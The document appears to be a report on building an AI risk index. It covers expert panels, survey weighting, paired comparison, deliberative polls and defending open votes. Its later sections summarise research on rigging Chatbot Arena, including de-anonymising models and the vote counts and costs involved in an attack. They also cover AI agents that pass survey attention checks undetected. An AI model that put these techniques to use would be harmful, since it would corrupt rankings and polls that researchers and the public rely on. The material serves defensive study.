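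Short-term accuracy in the tournament had no clear relation to views on existential risk, so weighting participants by their record would have changed the pooled estimate of catastrophe very little. For distant harms, it seems best to recruit both groups, weight members equally within each, and report a separate figure for each group. Users who see 12% and 2% can tell that informed people disagree by a factor of six, which a pooled figure of 7% would hide.

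### Interests and what to disclose

Panel members may also gain or lose from the result. Staff at an AI company might prefer low ratings, which make regulation less likely, while a safety researcher's next grant may depend on funders taking the danger seriously. Even honest ratings can differ by employer, since people tend to choose employers whose views they share. In Pew's data, experts' trust in AI companies also varied with who employed them.

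In the Delphi study, 4% of members who named their type of employer worked at a leading AI company, and about 69% worked at universities and other research organisations. If all the company employees had answered 40 points too low, the panel's average would have dropped by 1.6 points, whereas it would have risen by 3.4 if the research group had answered 5 points too high. A small bias in the largest group can therefore shift the average more than a large bias in a small group, and compilers who screen only for company employees will miss it.

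Saeri and colleagues disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis. The five core researchers declare no competing interests. Many of the 188 authors were also panel members. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some may work for organisations with a stake in AI, but argue that anonymity and pooling limit these members' influence. Anonymity does reduce pressure from colleagues and employers, but averaging removes a bias only where members' biases point in different directions.

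Some useful information is missing. Two of the authors work at the bank, and the panel named finance as one of the three most exposed sectors, yet the breakdown of employers doesn't separate financial firms from other companies. Nothing suggests that the bank affected that result, but readers can't check. Michael Noetel, who helped design and analyse the study, has also argued publicly that AI is thousands of times riskier than flying. A statement about financial interests wouldn't include that view, which matters because organisers write the questions.

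An index should therefore report how many people its compilers invited through each channel and how many replied, what jobs panel members hold and who funds their work, and whether the organisers have taken a public position on the risks. The compilers should also recompute the ranking leaving out the experts from each type of employer in turn. If weapons and cyberattacks stay near the top without the safety researchers and, separately, without the company staff, readers have much less reason to worry that the panel's makeup shaped the ranking.

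## Collecting public ratings by survey and by deliberation

Nobody has a list of all AI experts, so compilers can't check how well a panel represents them. For the general public, they can choose a sample that matches census figures for age, sex, region and level of education. They can survey this sample to record the opinions people already hold. They can also give participants information and time to discuss it, then record what they think afterwards. The results often differ, and which of them an index should use depends on its purpose.

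### Drawing and weighting a sample

In a probability sample, the organiser picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. A cheaper option is an opt-in panel, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. The polling firm then tries to correct for this self-selection. In *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters*, Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo (2026) describe how YouGov interviewed 1,045 people and kept 1,000 who matched a target sample on gender, age, race and education.

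With either kind of sample, some groups answer less often than others, and pollsters correct for this with weights. If graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, each graduate counts as 0.67 of a person and everyone else as 1.5. To match several characteristics, pollsters use a method called raking, in which they adjust the weights for one characteristic, then the next, and repeat until the weighted sample matches the population on all of them.

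Weighting makes a survey less precise, because the people with large weights have more influence on the result. The design effect is the factor by which the variance grows. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, it was 1.67. For a percentage near 50, the 95% margin of error is therefore

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,320) × √1.67 ≈ 3.5 points

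An unweighted random sample of about 790 people would be equally precise.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled. It doesn't cover people the survey never reaches, and weighting by age or education may not correct for their absence. In the Annenberg data, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Non-users made up 21% of adults. If the survey had missed all of them, the overall figure would have been about 35% instead of 39%. That error is tolerable, but compilers can only check for it if they ask respondents how often they use AI. Online surveys also have to screen out automated answers.

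### "Not sure" and other small decisions

The Annenberg researchers asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents could say they weren't sure, and the ranking depends on how compilers treat those answers.

| Area | Expect a negative effect | Not sure | Negative, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 69% | 8% | 75% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 12% | 69% |
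| Employment and jobs | 58% | 7% | 62% |
| Accuracy of online news | 51% | 9% | 56% |
| Environment | 48% | 15% | 57% |
| US competition with China | 43% | 30% | 61% |

Competition with China ranks eighth of the 13 areas among all respondents but fourth among those who gave an opinion. Both methods are valid, since the first shows how widespread a worry is and the second shows the views of people who have thought about the subject. Compilers should choose one method before they see the results.

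The Annenberg Public Policy Center warns against reading the 13 areas as a single ranking, because it asked about six of them in the summer and seven in February and March. Opinion can change a lot in that time. For example, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. Most respondents took part in both, which made the estimate of this change more precise. The margin of error for the change was 3.6 points among those who answered twice, and 4.9 points when the researchers treated the two surveys as separate samples. Separate samples would have to be nearly twice as large to match the smaller margin.

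Question order also affects ratings, because the first harm on a list can set the standard for the rest and respondents pay less attention towards the end. For the *USAFacts AP NORC State of Facts 2026 Topline* (2026), AP-NORC put the items of a long question in random order and showed half the sample the answer options in reverse. Individual answers may still depend on the order, but on average no item gains from its place on the list.

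A harder problem is that many people rate every harm as very serious. Suppose 40% of respondents give the top mark to everything, while the others give harm A an average of 4.0 and harm B an average of 3.5. The gap of 0.5 between the harms shrinks to 0.3 in the full sample. The compilers have paid for every respondent, but only 60% of them help rank the harms.

### Choosing between two harms

Paired comparison avoids this by asking which of two harms matters more. Salomon and colleagues used it to measure the severity of illnesses, with a probit model to turn the choices into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, does the same job with simpler arithmetic. It gives each harm a score, and the probability that a respondent picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

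P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

If A beats B in 60% of pairings, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and A stands ln 1.5 = 0.41 above B. If B also beats C in 60% of pairings, A stands 0.81 above C. The model then predicts that A will beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or in 69% of pairings. Compilers can check such predictions. If A and C each win half of their pairings, people are probably judging different pairs on different grounds, and a single scale doesn't describe their views.

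Software finds the set of scores that makes all the observed choices most probable. Respondents don't have to see every pair. A list of 40 harms has 780 pairs, and if 1,000 people judge 15 pairs each, every pair gets about 19 judgments and every harm appears about 750 times. That is enough to separate two harms whose scores differ by about 0.2, which corresponds to a 55–45 split, but closer harms are effectively tied.

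Paired comparison scores show only which harms matter more than others, because someone who thinks all the harms are terrible and someone who thinks they are all trivial can give identical answers. Compilers can add a familiar harm, such as road deaths, to give readers a point of reference. For the 40% who gave everything top marks, the method helps only if they have preferences that the rating scale failed to record. If they are indifferent and choose at random, a 60–40 preference among the others becomes 56–44 overall, and the difference in scores falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

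### A thousand Americans rank 136 statements

The best-known use of paired comparison on AI risk is an exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran in June 2023 and described in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning that it agreed to consider the results and respond. Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans whose demographics matched census figures used a website called All Our Ideas to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. They chose between two endings at a time and could also write their own.

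The organisers wrote 92 starting statements, and participants contributed another 44 that passed moderation. Each statement's score was based on its wins and losses, and was apparently the percentage of pairings it won. A simple win rate can overrate a statement that was paired with weak opponents, which a Bradley-Terry model would correct.

The top statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and that overreliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second, with 66. The next three were calls for controls on hate speech and violence, for AI that helps people instead of hurting them, and for AI not to be used for subversive purposes. A proposal to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild" came last.

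Participants had written all of the top five statements. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.3%. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the organisation behind the platform, presents the result as evidence that the public had expanded the experts' agenda. That is probably part of the explanation, but several of the winning statements also combined more than one concern. The third, for example, covered fact-checking, hate speech, planned violence, live-streamed violence and harmful questions. Such a statement can win votes from everyone who cares about any of those concerns. Other winning statements were so general that hardly anyone could object to them.

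Wording also had a large effect further down the list. A statement about AI spreading misinformation ranked 8th, while one about its use for disinformation ranked 35th. Disinformation is deliberate misinformation, but it is hard to believe that people consider it so much less important.

The organisers' choices also shaped the main finding, that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They had written their statements to help developers design tests for language models, so the list mixed harms with ways of measuring and preventing them. The governance category alone had 32 statements and ranked third of 15, after oversight and understanding. Misuse was the highest-ranked category of risk. But someone terrified of AI-designed weapons might vote for oversight because it could prevent them, so a ranking that mixes remedies with harms doesn't show which harms people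 fear most. Moderators also removed a statement that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", since nobody could act on it, so the most sceptical participants had no statement that expressed their view.

OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended a discussion with six participants. In its published reply, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation, and listed related work it was already doing. It did not name any decision it would change. For an index, the most useful lesson is to let participants propose harms, as this exercise did, but to split any that combine several outcomes before anyone votes.

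### How a deliberative poll works

Most people who took part in that exercise had probably spent little time thinking about AI policy. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), it aims to show the views a representative "microcosm" of the public would reach with more time and resources.

In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, worked with Meta to run the largest deliberative poll on AI. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, with another 1,108 in a control group.

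1. YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people and asked who would join an online discussion. About 5,500 were interested.
2. The organisers invited about 4,000 of these and assigned the other 1,500 to the control group, which only answered the surveys.
3. Those who took part received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. An advisory committee had vetted the materials.
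4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to speak and stepped in when people were rude.
5. Each group agreed on questions, and experts with competing views answered them in front of everyone.
6. Participants and the control group answered the survey again.

Only 9.4% of the people in the first survey joined the discussions. Weighting can match them to the population by age, gender and education, but not by willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group doesn't fully solve this problem. Of those invited to the discussions, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group completed its much easier task, so the two groups probably differed in motivation by the end. Other forums also lost many people. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that only 271 of the 570 people in the discussion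 and control groups of an Indian poll completed the final survey.

### What people thought afterwards

The lab held two further forums with Meta, on AI agents in 2024 and on AI glasses in November 2025. Its report on the latest forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) compares all three forums by the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

| Forum | Country | Before | After |
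|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

The share rose every time. But American participants in 2025 were still less positive after two days of discussion than those in 2023 had been before theirs, so events between 2023 and 2025, or differences between the samples, had a larger effect than the discussion.

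It isn't clear which part of a forum makes people more positive. In 2023 the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the surveys, so some had evidently just tried a chatbot for the first time, and that alone could have changed their minds. Participants also became more critical of chatbots in some ways and less critical in others. Chang and colleagues found that agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by over 11 points in Spain and the United States. Agreement that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically fell in all four countries, by 7 points in Brazil but by less than 1 in the United States. The experts in the Pew Research Center survey also worried more about AI's faults than about its social effects.

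The 2025 forum on AI glasses had 319 American participants. The share who opposed glasses that automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support fell only from 18% to 16%, so few of the new opponents can have been former supporters. "Don't know" answers fell from 13% to 4%, which matches about half of the increase in opposition. Discussion of unfamiliar harms may therefore do more to help people form an opinion than to change one they already have.

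The report compares these participants with a control group before the event but doesn't give the group's size or its answers afterwards, so readers can't tell how much participants would have changed without the forum. Gains in knowledge were also limited. The share who could define a "hallucination", a plausible but false answer from a chatbot, rose from 38% to 55%, but only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, about the same as before.

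In the same month the lab held its first forum with several AI companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, and reports 503 participants from the United States and India. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but were more open to this if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language. The lab announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies.

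Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll, not sponsored by an AI company, on the rules in Colorado's AI law. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The Stanford forums asked mainly about proposals for products and laws, and none seems to have asked people to rate a list of harms, so an index can use their method but not their results.

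### Ranking risks from fact sheets

Florig, Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for ranking risks, described in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001). Earlier exercises had described each risk differently, which made comparison difficult. To avoid this, experts first define the risks and decide which attributes matter, such as the number of deaths or how well scientists understand the risk, then describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout. Groups of lay people or others study the sheets, discuss them and rank the risks. The researchers tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school.

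*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports the second part of the study, in which 218 people ranked the school's risks in two ways. They ranked whole risks after reading about them, and they judged how much each attribute mattered, which implied a second ranking. The two rankings agreed reasonably well for both individuals and groups, and participants were very satisfied with their group's decisions and results. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even where they disagreed about how much the attributes mattered.

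That last result is not very surprising, because people will rank a risk higher if it is worse than another on every attribute, whatever they care about most. Agreement and consistency were lower for a set of "high-variance" risks. AI harms may be more like those, because ranking both pandemics and mass surveillance means choosing between very different kinds of loss. The 218 participants were professional risk managers, so the study can't show that lay groups would agree as much or be as satisfied.

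*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), a later paper in the *Journal of Risk Research*, applied the method to terrorism and other threats to homeland security. It compared the resulting ranking with one from a nationally representative survey and concluded that the deliberative ranking was better informed and showed less evidence of bias. The comparison can't separate the effect of the fact sheets from that of the discussion. The difference matters because sending 2,000 people a fact sheet is much cheaper than bringing them together to talk.

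An AI risk index could take its sheets from an expert panel. The sheet for voice-cloning fraud might give the panel's estimates of yearly losses and the number of victims, describe the typical victims, and show how much the experts disagree. But the public's ranking would then depend on the experts' judgments. If a sheet gives a harm a 20% chance of occurring, most readers will accept that figure, and an index that later combines the two groups' judgments will count the experts' estimate twice. Compilers who use such sheets should ask the public only how much each outcome matters, and leave likelihood to the experts.

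### Steering, polarisation and confident speakers

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result, even if every sentence in it is true. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Malkin and Alnemr list Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that have commissioned deliberative projects. A company that chooses the topic can avoid questions it doesn't want answered. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Stanford's usual safeguard is to have outsiders vet the materials, and in the industry-wide forum these reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project.

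Vetting can catch false or one-sided claims, but it can't show how much the briefing moved people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows how hard this is to judge. In its experiment, some participants prepared for a discussion by reflecting on the topic with an AI guide. Before the discussion began, they had already moved towards opposing facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The researchers acknowledge that either careful thought or steering by the AI could explain this shift. By the end of the discussion, people who had prepared without the guide had changed their opinions just as much.

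Compilers could test for steering by giving two random halves of the sample different briefings, each written by people with a different view of AI risk. If both halves end up with much the same ranking, the choice of briefing doesn't matter much. An extra survey between the briefing and the discussion would show which of them changed people's minds. A 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors included one.

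Discussion can also drive people apart. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to one another. It also cites a review of 80 papers in which about as many reported a rise in polarisation as a fall. Deliberative polls reduce the danger by assigning people to groups at random, so few groups consist only of people who agree.

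Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement in two of the Meta forums as the variance of people's answers. In the 2022 forum on virtual worlds, disagreement grew on 39% of the questions, compared with 3% in the control group. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, it grew on 9%, compared with 2% in the control group. Discussion sometimes divides people, but on AI it usually brought them closer together. Compilers should publish the spread of the ratings before and after discussion, because an average doesn't show whether division has grown.

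The control groups also showed that people's ordinary survey answers are unstable. Goyal and colleagues compared how people ranked relative to one another on each question in two surveys. On a typical question in 2023, about 31% of pairs of people in the control group swapped places, although nobody had given them any information between the surveys. Among those who deliberated, the figure was about 34%. Deliberation had a consistent effect, on 93% of questions, but most of the reshuffling would have happened without it. In the Annenberg survey, too, the correlations between people's answers four months apart were only 0.55 to 0.66. An index can still use survey averages because they are much steadier than individual answers.

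Confident speakers are a more serious problem. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 discussion groups from a 2021 forum on US politics and climate policy, using a language model to score each statement from 0 (opposed to the proposal) to 2 (in favour). Groups whose statements averaged 1.5 moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal, on a scale of 0 to 10, than groups that averaged 1. Members who said nothing on a topic moved in the same direction, by about three quarters as much. The study can't show that the speakers caused these shifts, because the briefing may have changed people's minds before anyone spoke.

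The link was stronger where speakers justified their views better. But the study counted a statement as well justified if it included examples or anecdotes. That could favour some AI harms over others, since many people know someone who has lost money to a scam, but nobody has a story about losing control of an advanced AI system. Time limits, such as the Stanford platform's 45 seconds, help share out speaking turns but don't prevent this.

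People in the same group also influence one another, so their answers aren't independent. If groups have eight members and a tenth of the variation in answers is between groups, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. A forum with 400 participants is then only as precise as a survey of about 235 people. This is why many small groups are better than a few large ones.

### Raw opinion, informed opinion or both

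After a weekend of briefings, participants no longer represent the public as it is, because they know more than the rest of the public. Fishkin would accept this, since deliberative polling is meant to show what people would think under better conditions. But a politician who bans a product because an informed sample disliked it will face voters who have not read the briefings.

Raw opinion is therefore the right choice for an index meant to show what people worry about now, or how that changes from year to year. It is also better for measuring the expert-public gap, because a briefing written by experts will tend to narrow the gap. Informed opinion is better for harms that most people have never heard of, and for deciding how much different kinds of harm should count, which takes some thought. Civic assemblies, a related format, are less suitable for an index. New America's *Assembling in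 the Age of AI* describes one in which 40 randomly chosen residents of a county in Washington State spent three weekends on the local government's use of AI and approved 35 recommendations, which an index can't convert into ratings.

Some surveys collect partly informed opinion by briefing respondents on each topic before asking for their views, as did those used in Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). This format costs far less than a forum and avoids the influence of confident speakers, but respondents can't ask questions. The report found that supporters of both parties agreed on most policies, including those on AI, but the organisers had picked questions on which earlier surveys had found such agreement. Compilers who use this format should choose which harms to ask about before they know how the public rates them.

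Replacing people with language models would be cheaper still, but it doesn't work yet. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried it on the South Korean reactor poll, using the survey records of real participants to create 498 simulated citizens, who then read and debated the arguments. The simulated citizens matched neither the real participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

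Compilers who can afford a forum can also report survey ratings, because recruiting for the forum already requires a large survey. At the 2023 take-up rate, finding 400 participants means interviewing about 4,200 people, whose answers are a good measure of public opinion before any briefing. The index can then report a survey rating and a forum rating for each harm. If a harm rises from 15th place in the survey to 3rd after the briefing, most people probably didn't know about it, as with global warming in the 1980s. If it stays in 15th place, the participants have considered it and still think other harms matter more. A regulator then has less reason to expect a public information campaign to change many minds.

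## Protecting an open vote from manipulation

Compilers may have to interview more than 4,000 people to fill a forum of 400. An open vote needs little more than a web page where anyone who finds it can take part. It can collect thousands of ratings in a day and reach countries where the compilers could not afford a survey. It can also run all year, so a new harm starts to get ratings as soon as somebody adds it to the list. Salomon and colleagues recruited more than half of their respondents this way.

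People who choose to vote are not typical, though. Nearly all the web respondents in that study had higher education, and adding more people like them would not have made the sample representative. An open vote can also have problems that a survey of invited people mostly avoids: an organisation can send its supporters to the page, one person can vote through many false accounts, an AI system can fill in the answers, and voters who see the current score can copy it.

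### What 200 false votes do

Suppose 2,000 people rate a harm from 1 to 10 and their average is 6.5. Someone who wants the harm to rank higher then adds 200 false votes of 10:

(2,000 × 6.5 + 200 × 10) / 2,200 = 6.82

The false votes make up 9% of the total and each is 3.5 points above the sincere average, so the average rises by 9% of 3.5, or 0.32 points. That could move a harm above several others in the ranking. In the MIT Delphi study, only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separated the top five risks. Raising this average by 0.1 points takes 59 false votes.

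Lowering the average is easier than raising it, because 6.5 is farther from the bottom of the scale than from the top. Two hundred votes of 1 would bring it down to 6.0. A company that wants its product's harms to look minor therefore has an easier job than a campaigner who wants them to look grave, at least for harms that sincere voters rate above the middle of the scale.

A median should resist this better than a mean, because it depends on how many votes lie above and below it, not on how far away they are. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest votes, here 10% at each end, and averages the rest. The table shows all three for two invented sets of 2,000 sincere votes. In the "close" set, 300 people vote 5, 600 vote 6, 900 vote 7 and 200 vote 8. In the "divided" set, the numbers of people voting 1 to 10 are, in order, 40, 60, 80, 160, 240, 340, 400, 340, 200 and 140.

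| | Sincere votes only | With 200 false votes of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, either set | 6.50 | 6.82 |
| Trimmed mean, close set | 6.50 | 6.67 |
| Trimmed mean, divided set | 6.61 | 6.95 |
| Median, either set | 7 | 7 |

The median doesn't move, and lifting it to 8 in the divided set would take 641 false votes. The trimmed mean moves half as much as the plain mean where voters mostly agree, but slightly more where they are divided. Trimming removes the 220 highest votes whether or not they are false, so sincere high votes that it would otherwise have removed now stay in. In the divided set, 180 more votes of 9 or 10 remain after trimming than without the false votes.

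The median also has drawbacks. On a ten-point scale it is nearly always a whole number, so most of forty harms would tie. A single false vote can also shift it noticeably. If half of the voters say 6 and half say 7, the median is 6.5, and one false high vote makes it 7. Nor does the median reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 45% of voters give a harm a 10 and the rest give it a 4, the median is 4, the same as if everyone had said 4, while the mean is 6.7. Those 45% may be the people who suffer the harm. As with expert ratings, the mean is the better default, with the median printed beside it. Compilers should look closely at the votes for any harm where the gap between the two has widened since the last edition.

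### Copying the score on the page

A displayed score can distort a vote even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. This effect is hard to measure by observation alone, because a comment or a harm with a high score may deserve it. For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore worked with a news site where readers vote on one another's comments. They randomly chose which comments would start with a higher score, a lower score or an unchanged one. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

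The next person to see a raised comment was 32% more likely to vote for it, and raised comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. Lowered comments attracted more negative votes, but also more positive votes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013) adds in his summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the team found little sign that a raised score had drawn in a different kind of voter, so at least some people had changed their opinion.

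The effect appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news. An AI harm could fall under either group of topics. Compilers also cannot rely on voters to correct an unfairly low score. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments and found that lowering a score left it 5% lower in the end for posts and 37% lower for comments. Raising a score left it 11% higher for posts but had no lasting effect for comments. None of these percentages should go into a correction formula, because the size and direction of the effect evidently vary from site to site and an up-vote on a comment is not a rating of a harm.

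Hiding the running totals is an easy remedy, and it also keeps anyone rigging the vote from knowing how many more false votes they need. However, visitors lose the small reward of seeing their vote added to the totals, and some may not bother to take part. Showing the totals only to people who have already voted would preserve that reward, but those people could pass the figures on. If the vote never closes, the organizers could publish results once a quarter.

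Compilers can also decide which harms each visitor rates. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) notes that people can manipulate popularity scores by recruiting raters for particular items, and that assigning items to raters reduces this bias. If each visitor to a list of 40 harms rates a random ten, a campaign's supporters will see their chosen harm only a quarter of the time, so the campaign needs four times as many supporters. However, someone who visits the page because of a harm they have suffered will probably not get to rate it.

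### Rigging a leaderboard of AI models

Researchers have measured the weaknesses of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, more carefully than those of any other open vote. A visitor types a request, two models chosen at random answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the Bradley-Terry statistical model to turn the votes into a ranking. Developers have a reason to cheat because a high rank is good publicity.

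In 2025, two teams tested how hard it would be to manipulate an open vote, using copies of about 1.7 million past votes rather than the real leaderboard. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy, which defeats the anonymity. They then simulated an attacker who votes for that model whenever it appears. Moving up one place within the top five took between 322 and 1,236 votes, depending on the model. Moving from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, but moving from 129th to 125th, at the bottom of the table, took only 381, partly because models there had fewer votes to begin with.

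The attacker also has to go through many comparisons in which the chosen model doesn't appear. Those 3,127 votes required 206,000 comparisons, or about 66 for each useful vote. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that the other comparisons can be useful too. In the Bradley-Terry model every score depends on all the others, so a vote against a rival's strongest opponent, for example, shifts all the scores slightly. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who used every comparison gained about ten places on average, while one who voted only when the chosen model appeared gained four. In some cases a few hundred votes were enough to change a rank.

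A vote on harms would be easier to rig than Chatbot Arena's vote on AI models. Chatbot Arena tries to hide which model is which, though *InterPol* (2026) reports that stronger methods of recognising them keep appearing. A question about harms has to name them, so anyone trying to move voice-cloning fraud up or down the ranking could see when it came up. On a list of 40 harms, that would happen often, because each harm is in one of every 20 pairs.

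Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as a sum:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + preparation

Limiting how much each account can do forces an attacker to use more accounts, and requiring logins makes each account more expensive. A CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop bots, makes each action more expensive. Without any defences, the attacker pays only for preparation, which the team estimated at $440. If the site accepted only requests that nobody had used before, each action would cost the attacker about $2.20 more. Moving the fifth-placed model up one place took 18,000 comparisons, so the attack would then cost about $40,000.

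Verified accounts protect a small vote less. If each account can rate a harm once and a verified account costs the attacker a dollar, the 200 false votes in the earlier example cost $200. Logins also put off honest people. Huang and colleagues expect that users may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. This is a particular concern for an AI risk index because people who distrust technology companies may refuse to sign in through one, which would lower the ratings of AI harms even without fraud.

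Anomaly detection flags accounts whose votes would be very unlikely to come from an ordinary user. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of 1%, so the test also flags about 20 of every 2,000 honest voters. It caught attackers who voted at random in the comparisons they didn't care about, but missed those who copied the public ranking there. The team's solution was to publish a slightly scrambled ranking, which makes anyone who copies it detectable but also misinforms everyone else.

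Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote for a model whose opponent was at least 70% likely to win, but the most effective attacks still gained six or seven places. The filter would also be a poor choice for an index, because if 75% of people think harm A is worse than harm B, it discards the other 25% of votes and makes the result look unanimous.

Both teams had warned Chatbot Arena in late summer 2024, months before they published. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to rig the real leaderboard, but this is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker who imitates ordinary voters would leave little evidence. It already had bot protection, vote limits and a system for spotting malicious users, and it began adding logins and CAPTCHAs with help from Huang and colleagues.

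### When software fills in the answers

Survey firms have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model that gave answers consistent with an invented age, income and education and had a memory of its earlier answers. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, split evenly across 20 different checks. Westwood also found that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, the race was so close that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead.

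Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a check is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel, where the firm tracks each member's identity, device and past answers. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but their point is good, and Westwood himself thinks surveys that sample from postal addresses are probably immune. An open vote has no such panel, so Westwood's result applies to it almost directly.

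For paid panels, measurements from 2026 mostly support the critics. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with 16% of 400 answers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't test its detection tool.

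Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on AI agents, and kept the five that nearly all the people passed and many of the agents failed. The share of online respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text, but the suspicious answers still distorted the results. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI to fill in surveys as far more acceptable than the in-person group did (2.33 against 0.86), and most of that difference disappeared when the researchers removed those answers.

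People who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem, and a small one on Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to 712,930 submissions. They found AI help in 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. Researchers hardly ever refused to pay for them, even in the 60 cases where the instructions explicitly banned AI. Because a few people are responsible for most of the AI use, a platform can look for repeat offenders across surveys, which an open vote without accounts can't do.

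The figures are low partly because an agent can cost more to run than a survey pays. One agent, whose designer knew Zhang and colleagues' tests in advance, got past every test it attempted, but it cost $6.23 per survey when the survey paid $1. Someone who wants to shift an AI risk index doesn't need to make a profit, though, and could buy 200 such responses for about $1,250.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI agents through a survey about attitudes to AI, 40 times each. Three ran on the team's own computer for the price of the electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. The agents' free-text answers differed from people's much more than their ratings did, so an open vote should include at least one question that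 voters answer in their own words, even if the index never uses the answers.

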